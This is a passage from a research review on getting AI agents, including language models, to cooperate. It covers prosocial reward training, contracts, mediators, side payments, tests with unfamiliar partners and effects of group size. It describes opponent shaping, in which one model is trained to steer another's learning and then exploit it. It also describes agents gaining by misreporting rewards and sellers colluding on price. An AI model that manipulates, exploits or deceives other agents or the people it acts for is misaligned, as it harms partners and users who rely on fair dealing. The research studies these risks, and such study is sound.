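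Tennant and colleagues found that training with moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned in earlier training. This is useful because a developer may discover that an agent is selfish only after training it for profit. They also tested the trained models in four other simple games, and some of the moral strategies carried over. But all the games had two players and two actions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a model would recognise exploitation in an open-ended negotiation.

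Other work has trained models on moral reasoning rather than on games. In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's score for following deontological ethics on new problems from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics, which concerns good character, had little effect, probably because the model already tended to follow it, with a score of 0.586. These scores measure which moral framework a model tends to follow, not how it would treat a partner whose interests conflict with its own.

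*GTAlign* (2025) applies a joint welfare objective to conversations between a user and an assistant. It gives each a welfare score and compares four rewards: the user's score alone, the assistant's score alone, a weighted sum of the two, and a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each score to a power and multiplies the results. The Cobb-Douglas reward performed best, raising social welfare by an average of 7.2%. Like the Nash product, it falls to zero if either party gets nothing, so the model can't make up for neglecting one by serving the other. But the developer defines both scores in *GTAlign*, while two rival companies would have to negotiate over them.

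### Shaping another model's learning

Opponent shaping can also train a language model to exploit its partner effectively. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) introduced a method called ShapeLLM and tested it on pairs of the same small Gemma 2 model. One model, the learner, was trained to maximise its own reward. The other, the shaper, was trained to maximise its total reward over the learner's whole training period.

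The training worked as follows:

1. The two models played 20 rounds, each choosing its action with a single word or letter.
2. The learner updated its policy to earn more, while the shaper's policy stayed the same.
3. They repeated this until they had played five sets of 20 rounds. The shaper's prompt included a running count of every outcome so far, so it could see how its partner was changing.
4. The shaper then updated its own policy using its total reward from all five sets.

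The shaper did not need access to its partner's parameters or rewards. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator gave a reward of 4 instead of 5. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies (pure conflict) | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
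| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in which the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper did better than any extortion strategy of the kind Press and Dyson described. It cooperated enough at first to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly stopped. The learner ended up with 0.10, although it could have had at least 1 by always defecting, so its training failed even when judged only by the learner's own score. The shaper also succeeded against learners that started out less cooperative, but took longer.

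Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because its prompt contained more information. They gave an ordinary learner a running count of outcomes within each set of rounds, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players still ended up defecting.

Whether shaping did harm depended on the shaper's incentives. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of the runs with two ordinary learners settled on hare, but a selfish shaper led its partner to hunt stag in every run, because that was best for both. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper got its partner to cooperate and then exploited it. It cooperated in return only when the researchers raised its own payoff for mutual cooperation to 6. When they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, cooperation became its best choice whatever its partner did, so the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

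These results suggest that if a company's agents keep learning from their dealings with others, a rival could train them to accept bad terms without breaking into the company's systems. However, the models were small and could only choose between two actions. They could not explain, promise or threaten, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether conversation would make shaping easier or harder.

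### Tests on larger models

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of Advantage Alignment or ShapeLLM on a frontier model. Researchers have trained larger models in related ways, but mostly for a different purpose.

The closest example in size is a negotiator with 30 billion parameters in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). It was rewarded for its own economic gain, which a program could check. In negotiations it had not trained on, it obtained more than twice the reward and share of the surplus that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Similarly, in exploitation tests by Piche and colleagues, a specially trained small model beat a larger general one. The negotiator's results are weak evidence about cooperation, because a negotiator can increase its share without increasing the total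 surplus.

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) builds a standard of fairness into a negotiator's reward. For each negotiation over several issues, the trainer lists every possible deal and keeps those that are both Pareto-efficient and envy-free, meaning that neither side would rather have the other's share. Each agent's reference point is the best result it could get from any of these deals. Its reward changes fastest around that point, so moving from a poor deal to a fair one raises the reward more than gaining a little extra beyond it. The agent still gets no reward for its partner's gains, and the method has so far trained only small models. Listing every deal would also be impossible in most real negotiations.

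Developers can also train a larger model to imitate example choices rather than discover them through play. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. The choices were calculated for two kinds of player, one purely selfish and one with moral preferences. Imitation avoids the instability of training two agents together, but the model never practises against a partner that is trying to exploit it.

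Larger models without special training differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and it changed unpredictably from one version of a model to the next. In games with a known end, Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when a partner could no longer punish defection. The newest Google models cooperated until the last round and then always defected. A cooperative objective could therefore have very different effects on different models, and a developer would have to test it again with each release. *CoopEval* (2026) instead compares mechanisms that change the game rather than the model.

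Large models also have plenty of room to negotiate better deals. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models negotiated contracts as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. They usually reached agreement, but Claude's deals came close to the highest possible joint gain only 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4's only 14.5%. For each model, only 8% to 9% of deals were both efficient and reasonably fair.

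## Can side payments and contracts make cooperation pay?

Agents can also change one another's incentives by paying for cooperation or agreeing to fines for defection. The agents can stay entirely selfish, so nobody has to train them to care about others or to retaliate. In tests on language models, contracts captured about 80% of the possible gains from cooperation, more than repeated play or reputation did. But in all the experiments so far, software made the payments automatically, and real agents would need someone to enforce them.

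### A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two agents agree that whoever defects pays the other t. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **Row defects** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − t by defecting, so cooperating is better when the payment t is above 2. Against a defector, it gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when t is above 1. A payment above 2 therefore makes cooperating the best choice whatever the other agent does. At t = 3, a lone defector gets 2, and a lone cooperator gets 3, as it would from mutual cooperation. A payment between 1 and 2 turns the game into Chicken, as a small prosocial weight does.

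The contract also changes what self-interested agents learn. It adds t to the gradient for an agent's probability of cooperating, making the gradient t − 1 − q, where q is the partner's probability of cooperating. At t = 3 the gradient is always at least 1, so both agents learn to cooperate from any starting point.

Selfish agents have a reason to sign the contract, because each expects a payoff of 3 with it and 1 without it. Either agent can refuse, which they can't do when a designer has fixed how rewards are shared. Requiring both signatures matters because agents who can only commit to payments unilaterally will not reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, according to a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that *CoopEval* cites.

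### Gifts

The simplest side payment is a gift with no conditions attached. In a single round, an agent that gives something away loses it whatever its partner does. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that such gifts add no new equilibria to a one-round game if agents don't choose their actions at random. Gifts can still help agents learn to cooperate during training in a Stag Hunt, where a gift reduces the recipient's risk from hunting stag. In a repeated game, an agent can also make its behaviour depend on whether it receives a gift.

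Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested gifts in a version of Harvest with ten agents. Agents could fire a beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps, or a second beam that divided a gift of 1 point among everyone it reached. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for who pays:

- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses the point.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent can give away 40 points per game, which it cannot keep for itself.
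- **Replenishable budget:** each agent gains 1 point to give away for every two apples it collects.

Agents with either kind of budget did no better than agents without gifts. From about the 1,500th to the 3,500th training game, they stripped the orchard and earned little. Agents under the zero-sum rule avoided this collapse and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 games sooner.

Generosity explains only part of this. During training, agents sometimes acted at random, and a random gift cost them a point if anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to remove others to avoid such gifts, so they already had good aim when they later needed to reduce competition for apples. By the end of training, agents had almost stopped giving under all three rules. Gifts may have encouraged restraint, because zero-sum agents became greedy more slowly when the researchers disabled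 both beams.

### Learning what to pay

An agent that learns by trial and error has trouble discovering that payments work. It loses the payment immediately, but the recipient may change its behaviour only after many more games. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, introduced a method called LIO for this problem. Each agent has one network for choosing actions and another for choosing payments, which can depend on what the other agents have just done. Training repeats four steps:

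1. The agents play and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payment network to increase its own reward in the new games, minus α times what it paid out.

LIO is a form of opponent shaping that uses payments instead of retaliation. Yang and colleagues tested it in the game Escape Room, where an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent gives up 1 to pull a lever. Ordinary learners ended with a negative total. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum total of 9, and groups of three, in which two had to pull the lever, came close to their maximum of 8. Agents that made payments as ordinary actions sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely between runs. In a two-player Cleanup game, one LIO agent cleaned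 the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner.

Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But when only one agent used LIO, it defected while getting its partner to cooperate. This can be attractive under the usual payoffs. An agent that defects and pays its partner 1.1 for cooperating keeps 3.9, while the partner gets 1.1, only slightly more than the 1 it would get by defecting.

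Payments in these experiments often cost the payer almost nothing. Yang and colleagues set α, the weight on the payer's cost, to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, so those results are closer to an outside subsidy than to payments between agents. They found that a higher cost could drive payments to zero before recipients had learned to respond. In Escape Room, the payer bore the full cost, but the payment network's learning rate for the cost was one-tenth of its rate for the benefit. Recipients could not refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent an agent from using payments to exploit others.

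*D3C* (2020), which presents a competing method, also cautions that LIO requires each agent to know the others' policies and returns. It adds that an ordinary learning method also reached the best total in the simplified Cleanup game that Yang and colleagues used, so the agents may not have needed payments there. Yang and colleagues did test a version of LIO that infers policies from observed actions, but it solved Escape Room more slowly and still required knowing what the other agents saw and earned.

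### When the payoffs change

A payment that once deterred defection can become too small. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes ten times larger, an agent gains 20 by exploiting a cooperator, and a fine of 3 no longer stops it.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness. LIO agents cooperated under the original payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma but not after the researchers rescaled them. Inequality-averse agents failed to cooperate in either version. In another method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, which must be at least P − S and at least a third of T − R. The minimum value is 1 with the usual payoffs and 10 with payoffs ten times larger.

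The proposed alternative, DRIVE, calculates the transfer from the agents' current rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. With two agents, a negative difference lowers the first agent's reward and raises the neighbour's by the same amount.

Suppose one agent keeps exploiting another, getting 5 a round while its partner averages 0. The difference of −5 reduces the exploiter's reward to 0 and raises its partner's to 5. The exploiter would have done better by cooperating for a reward of 3, and the same is true if every payoff is ten times larger. DRIVE sustained cooperation in both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Altmann and colleagues report that it also did so in longer games with changing rewards.

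The analysis covers only changes that affect everyone's rewards in the same way, so it doesn't help when one company measures its payoffs in larger units than another. It also shows that cooperating is more rewarding, but doesn't guarantee that learning agents will settle on it. DRIVE also depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. If the exploiter in the example reported a reward of 1 instead of 5, it would lose only 1 and keep 4, which is more than it would get by cooperating.

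### Contracts that agents propose themselves

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let the agents design the contract. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, which can depend on the state of the world and the agents' actions. The contract can also include a payment on signing. If any agent vetoes the proposal, they all play the original game. If all accept, the transfers apply. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes what each action earns.

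In Cleanup, for example, an agent could offer to pay others for each polluted square they clean. An earlier type of contract bound agents to particular actions instead. No selfish agent would sign one that required it to clean, because cleaning alone earns it no reward. The designer would also have to program what "cleaning" meant.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts gives the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent could gain by changing its own at any point in the game, including points the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as refusing to clean even under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile. The theorem requires that:

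- every agent can see the full state of the game;
- contracts can depend on the state and on every agent's action;
- transfers can be as large as the most an agent could earn or lose in the whole game.

The second condition can be relaxed if the next state always reveals who departed from the best joint policy. A contract can then depend on states alone, so it is much simpler to write.

The proof works because the proposer can keep the whole gain. Other agents accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than the original game, so the proposer wants the total payoff to be as large as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets 1 without a contract. The row agent could propose the fine of 3 and a signing payment of 2 from the column agent. Both would then cooperate, and the row agent would get 5 and the column agent 1. This split is even more lopsided than the one in the earlier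 extortion example, which left the partner a share of the gain. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge the unfairness, which matters little in a fleet of robots with one owner but a great deal when agents act for separate principals.

The experiments covered contracts among two, four and eight agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an investment game, Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game. After the same number of steps, the training method MOCA did about as well as, or better than, a single controller trained on the total reward. The controller had to learn over every combination of the agents' actions, which may be why it sometimes fell behind. Standard reinforcement learning also came close to the best total reward in several of the games once agents could sign contracts.

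### Letting a mediator act

A mediator is a third party that agents can choose to let act for them. It publishes its plan in advance, and its actions depend on who has delegated to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator could promise to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone.

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
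|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse than cooperating or defecting directly, and it is better than both when the partner also delegates. The agents don't need to transfer anything, which helps when they have no currency that both value, but they do have to let the mediator act for them. A mediator that only recommended actions would not solve the dilemma, because defecting would still be each agent's best choice. Another drawback of this plan is that an agent that trusts its partner and cooperates without delegating gets 0.

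### Six language models and four mechanisms

*CoopEval*, released in April 2026, compares contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

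The models played four dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a pricing game in which two sellers could undercut each other, and a game in which one player chose whether to invest with another, who chose whether to share the returns.

For mediators and contracts, every model proposed a design, and the players voted on which to use. In the table, 0 is the result when everyone defects, and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates fully.

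| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and see the last three rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | Partners change each round, and players see a new partner's past games | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, wider record | Players also see the past games of their partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
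| Mediation | Players can delegate to the winning mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Players can sign the winning contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The selection column simulates users who gradually switch to models that score better. Without a mechanism, this switching removed the few models that cooperated and left the group slightly worse off. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that defected too often or failed to use the mechanism, and nearly all the remaining models cooperated. In a population of capable models, contracts therefore had little advantage over mediators or even repetition.

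In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and reputation with the wider record can all make full cooperation an equilibrium in these games. But everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium, even with the contracts in *CoopEval*. Christoffersen and colleagues could rule out bad equilibria partly because, in their setup, one agent makes a single offer and can claim the whole gain.

The large gaps in the table are more reliable than the small ones. Results varied enough between the four games that the differences between the two forms of reputation, and between repetition and mediation, could be due to chance.

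Models also benefited unequally, which the averages don't show. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have received from full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes too nice to models that defected. Claude's score rose to 0.80 after selection reduced the number of defectors.

Models were usually good at designing contracts, though this varied by game. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. In the investment game, 83% of Claude's proposals did this, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models. One good proposal was often enough, because the players could vote for it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B had more trouble with contracts, and didn't reliably coordinate in a Stag Hunt even when they could sign one.

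### What contracts need in order to work

*CoopEval* argues that prosocial training, unlike contracts and mediators, helps only if users or model providers choose to deploy it. Competition can discourage them from doing so, since selfish partners exploited the models that Piche and colleagues trained on summed rewards. Contracts and mediators can work even when every agent is selfish, and selection in *CoopEval* increased cooperation.

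However, these mechanisms also need things a provider can't supply alone: someone to make defectors pay, a way to see what the agents do, and a record of it that all parties trust. In the experiments, software provided all three. A fine for false advertising would be harder to apply, because someone would first have to detect the false claim and prove who made it. Agreements between rival companies would face the same problems with larger stakes. Repetition needs less outside support, since each agent only has to see and remember what its partner did.

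Another proposal is to charge each agent for the harm it causes others, without waiting for the parties to negotiate. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator reduces the partner's payoff from 3 to 0, so the charge is 3 and the defector is left with 2. Defecting against a defector reduces the partner's payoff from 5 to 1, so the charge is 4 and the agent is left with −3. Cooperating is better in both cases, since it yields 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector.

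The charge gives even a selfish agent the same incentives as training on the sum of both payoffs would. The charge can also cover harm to people who never signed a contract. But an authority has to impose it and estimate what everyone would have received if the agent had acted differently.

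## Does trained cooperation hold with new partners, larger groups and other environments?

Cooperation that agents learn in training often weakens when their partners, group size or environment changes. In most experiments so far, researchers tested agents under the same conditions they were trained in, but a company that releases an agent may not control any of those conditions.

Self-play scores can overstate how well agents cooperate with new partners, because agents that train together learn conventions that others don't share. Suppose two players each pick one of three colours and earn 1 if they match. Any pair that trains together can settle on a colour and always earn 1. If different pairs settle on colours at random, agents from separate pairs will match only a third of the time. Stastny and colleagues found that conflicting standards of fairness cause similar failures when players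 also care which outcome they reach.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

DeepMind's Melting Pot was an early large test of how trained agents deal with unfamiliar agents. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether they will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to drive well in both cases.

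Melting Pot contains 21 simulated games. Agents can train in a game without limit, but most of the tests add "background" agents that they have never met, and the trained agents can't update their policies during a test. There are three kinds of test:

- **Resident:** the trained agents are the majority, and a few strangers join them.
- **Visitor:** one or a few trained agents join a majority of strangers.
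- **Universalization:** copies of a single trained policy fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, using either each agent's own reward (selfish) or the group's average reward (prosocial). The table gives average returns per agent for one algorithm, OPRE. The last two columns average the results of all resident and visitor tests in each game.

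| Game | Self-play, selfish | Self-play, prosocial | New partners, selfish | New partners, prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7.1 | 22.8 | 21.9 | 7.1 |
| Stag Hunt | 29.5 | 41.6 | 33.6 | 15.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 10.4 | 10.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Commons Harvest (open orchard) | 16.2 | 64.0 | 16.4 | 17.1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial agents earned three times as much as selfish ones in self-play, but only a third as much with new partners. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents met only cooperators in training, so they never learned to protect themselves from defectors.

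These scores leave out what the strangers earned, so an agent can score well by exploiting them. The selfish agents probably did this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they earned three times as much with strangers as with each other. Across the games, strangers usually earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The results are therefore good evidence that prosocial agents were exploitable, but they don't show that prosocial training made the whole group worse off.

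In the river-cleaning game, Clean Up, only prosocial agents learned to do much better than random play. With V-MPO, another of the algorithms, they averaged 188.6 in self-play, while selfish agents got 0. But the average fell to 13.5 when every player was a copy of one prosocial policy, probably because some agents had learned to clean and others to eat, and a group with only one kind would do badly.

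These were small networks with one training run for each game and algorithm. Language models might do better with strangers because they have learned many human conventions from text. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a NeurIPS 2024 contest that tested this. In its text-based scenarios, merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, and villages negotiated an alliance against raiders.

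Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on the same Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code that controlled the model's prompts, memory and calculations, but they didn't train the model itself. They could practise on public scenarios before the organisers tested the agents in 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners, some of which did not cooperate.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. Only five agents did reliably better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

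Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted their code to those scenarios. The low scores are weak evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 was small and sometimes produced irrelevant text. The contest also can't show how well cooperative training carries over, because it involved no training.

### Why group size can reverse the result

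A prosocial reward that works in a small group can fail in a large one, even if every agent has the same reward. Suppose each agent in a public goods game can keep a coin or put it into a common fund, which doubles the coin and splits the result equally among all the agents. Each agent's reward is its own gain plus 0.4 times the total gain of the others. Keeping a coin therefore adds 1 to an agent's reward. Contributing it adds 1.1 in a group of four but only 0.92 in a group of ten, so the same reward favors contributing in the small group and keeping the coin in the large one.

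With four players, a contributed coin becomes two, which the players split equally, getting 0.5 each. The contributor loses 0.5, and the other three gain 1.5 between them. An agent that weights others' gains at 0.4 counts this as 0.6, which exceeds its own loss, so it contributes. With 40 players, each gets only 0.05. The contributor loses 0.95, and the others' total gain of 1.95 counts for 0.78, so the same agent keeps its coin.

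| Players | Contributor's own loss | Others' gains, counted at 0.4 | Weight above which contributing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.49 |

With N players, the weight must exceed (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)), which approaches 0.5 as the group grows, so a weight of 0.5 would be enough at any size in this game. But if the fund increased contributions by only 60%, as in the investment game of Koster and colleagues, a very large group would need a weight of about 0.625. A designer who doesn't know how productive cooperation will be can't know in advance what weight is enough, and a very high weight makes the agent easier to exploit.

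Sharing rewards has the same problem. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) studies agents that each keep a fraction of their reward and divide the rest equally among the others, and calculates the largest fraction they can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the game above, that limit is 2/N for N agents, so agents can keep up to half their reward in a group of four, but only 5% in a group of 40.

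Reciprocity also weakens in larger groups. In the group of four, a player who stops contributing gains 0.5 a round, and one other player can cancel that gain by withholding a coin. In the group of 40, the player gains 0.95, and each coin another player withholds costs it only 0.05. Nineteen others would have to retaliate to cancel the gain, and their retaliation would also hurt everyone still contributing.

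Language models have also cooperated less in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three social dilemmas, then simulated how more successful strategies would spread. In groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate in all three games and left the groups with low payoffs. In groups of four, some cooperation survived in two of the games. None of these models had been trained on a cooperative objective, so the study doesn't show whether such training would have prevented the decline in cooperation.

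Larger groups can do worse even when their members' interests don't conflict. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), players adjusted their guesses using feedback about the group as a whole. Both people and language models did worse in larger groups, but the drop was often greater for the models. Some people, but no models, kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. More people did this as groups grew.

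### When the rules are unfamiliar too

Melting Pot changes an agent's partners but leaves it in a game it knows. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps this restriction so that it can measure social skills separately. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, vary the environment as well, using new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules:

- In **OpenCleanup**, agents have to discover which pairs of tools clean which kinds of waste. There are more than 57 million possible sets of rules.
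- In **OpenHarvest**, the points an apple is worth and the speed at which it grows back depend on its colour and ripeness. There are more than 60 million possible sets of rules.

Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps. The rules and the map change only between episodes, so agents can learn the rules in early trials and use them in later ones. They can't talk to each other or see each other's scores, but they can keep notes.

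Guo and colleagues tested eight language models in teams of five copies, with each agent trying to maximise its own score. The next table gives the OpenHarvest results.

| Model | Apple values known by the last trial | Apples eaten at their most valuable stage | Average return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
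| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

Most models learned a similar share of the apple values, but Claude Opus 5.5 used this knowledge much better. It was the only model that kept the orchard alive for much longer by waiting for apples to grow back. Even so, every team ate the last apple before the end of every trial. Claude's teams lasted longest in the second trial and then got worse, because most of the agents decided that the others, which were copies of the same model, would take any apples they left. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that longer histories can reduce cooperation.

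In OpenCleanup, nearly every model improved after the first trial. Claude's teams ate their first apple at step 157 in the first trial and at about step 47 in later ones. But over time, fewer agents usually did the cleaning. This could be a sensible division of labour, so Guo and colleagues also measured each team's total cleaning. Claude and Gemma 4 kept cleaning at a high level. The two GPT-6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which looks more like free-riding.

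Guo and colleagues then formed mixed teams of five different models. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than it had among its own copies. The models that cleaned least gained the most. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. In OpenHarvest, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to grow back, and its return fell to the others' level.

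The difference probably comes from the incentives. When Guo and colleagues gave copies of GPT-6-Luna cooperative or selfish instructions, a lone cooperator in OpenCleanup earned more than agents did when everyone was selfish, because no apples grow unless someone cleans. In OpenHarvest, agents always earned more by being selfish than by cooperating. OpenCleanup is closer to Chicken, and OpenHarvest to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

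The experiments covered only three sets of rules per game, so small differences between models could be due to chance. The models also had no training on these games or on a cooperative objective. Still, the mixed teams show that a model's behaviour with copies of itself is a poor guide to how it will behave, or how much it will earn, with other models.

### When reward and cooperation come apart

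Agents can earn a high reward without cooperating. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on the team's total reward. Each agent chose actions from a menu, such as cleaning a particular patch of dirt, and a program carried out the movements. Each agent also had its own small set of added weights, so agents could learn different roles.

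Two agents learned to cook in a version of the game Overcooked where either could make soup alone. Their deliveries rose from 0.2 to 6.8 per game with little teamwork. One agent did nearly all the work, the other chose to wait 72% of the time, and they never passed anything to each other. When Mao and Perrault put each agent in the kitchen alone, both could still deliver soup.

In a second kitchen, neither agent could reach everything it needed. Agents trained there delivered 7.6 soups together and none alone, so they had learned to depend on each other. Agents earned similar rewards in the two kitchens, but only those in the second cooperated.

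Mao and Perrault use Commons Harvest as an example of cooperation improving with little change in the reward. Before training, seven agents destroyed all six patches of apples by about step 200. After training, about 2.5 patches on average were still alive at step 400. Mao and Perrault describe the reward as nearly flat, but it rose 28%, from 76.7 apples to 98.3. The reward did reflect the improvement but understated it, partly because apples left on the trees when a game ends count for nothing.

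Studies that report only the collective return don't show which agents the result depends on or whether it will last. The return can rise because agents work together or because one agent learns to do everything. It can also rise while the group uses up a resource it will need after the test ends.

Measuring behaviour also has limits, because the same action can be cooperative in one game and not in another. An agent that waited in the first kitchen was leaving the work to its partner, but in Commons Harvest most of the agents waited while about two harvested, and this kept the apples growing. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as cooperation in each game, preferably before they see the results. Removing one agent, as Mao and Perrault did, is a useful check because it shows whether the others need that agent.

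### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of a cooperative objective would include:

- **Held-out partners:** the agents should meet agents from other training runs and other developers, including some with different conventions. The results should include what those partners earn.
- **Selfish learners:** researchers should train a new agent to exploit the finished ones, as Piche and colleagues did, because fixed selfish partners may miss weaknesses that a learner would find.
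- **Several group sizes:** these should include sizes at which the objective no longer makes cooperation worthwhile on paper. Researchers should test the agents both before and after further training at each size, because a policy may keep cooperating out of habit until it learns otherwise.
- **Behaviour as well as reward:** depending on the game, this could mean recording who does the work, who benefits, and what remains of a shared resource.

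Each test also needs several training runs, since some can fail, as happened with Advantage Alignment. None of these studies meets all four requirements. Melting Pot tests agents with many kinds of strangers, but its main score leaves out the strangers' rewards. Mao and Perrault examined behaviour closely, but only among agents that had trained together.

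## When does cooperation among agents harm other people?

Whether an outcome is Pareto-efficient depends on which people are counted. Suppose two sellers offer the same good, which costs them 10 per unit to supply. Each of 100 buyers values the good at 20 and buys one unit from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly between the sellers.

| Price at both sellers | Sellers' total profit | Buyers' total gain |
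|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100 | 900 |
| 19 | 900 | 100 |

If only the sellers count, a price of 11 is inefficient, because each would earn 450 instead of 50 at a price of 19. If the buyers count too, both prices are efficient, because moving from either to the other makes somebody worse off.

The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma. At a price of 19, each earns 450, but a seller that drops to 18 takes every buyer and earns 800. If its rival follows, each earns 400, and either can then gain by cutting to 17. Undercutting stays profitable until the price is close to cost. This competition is destructive for the sellers, but it saves the buyers 800.

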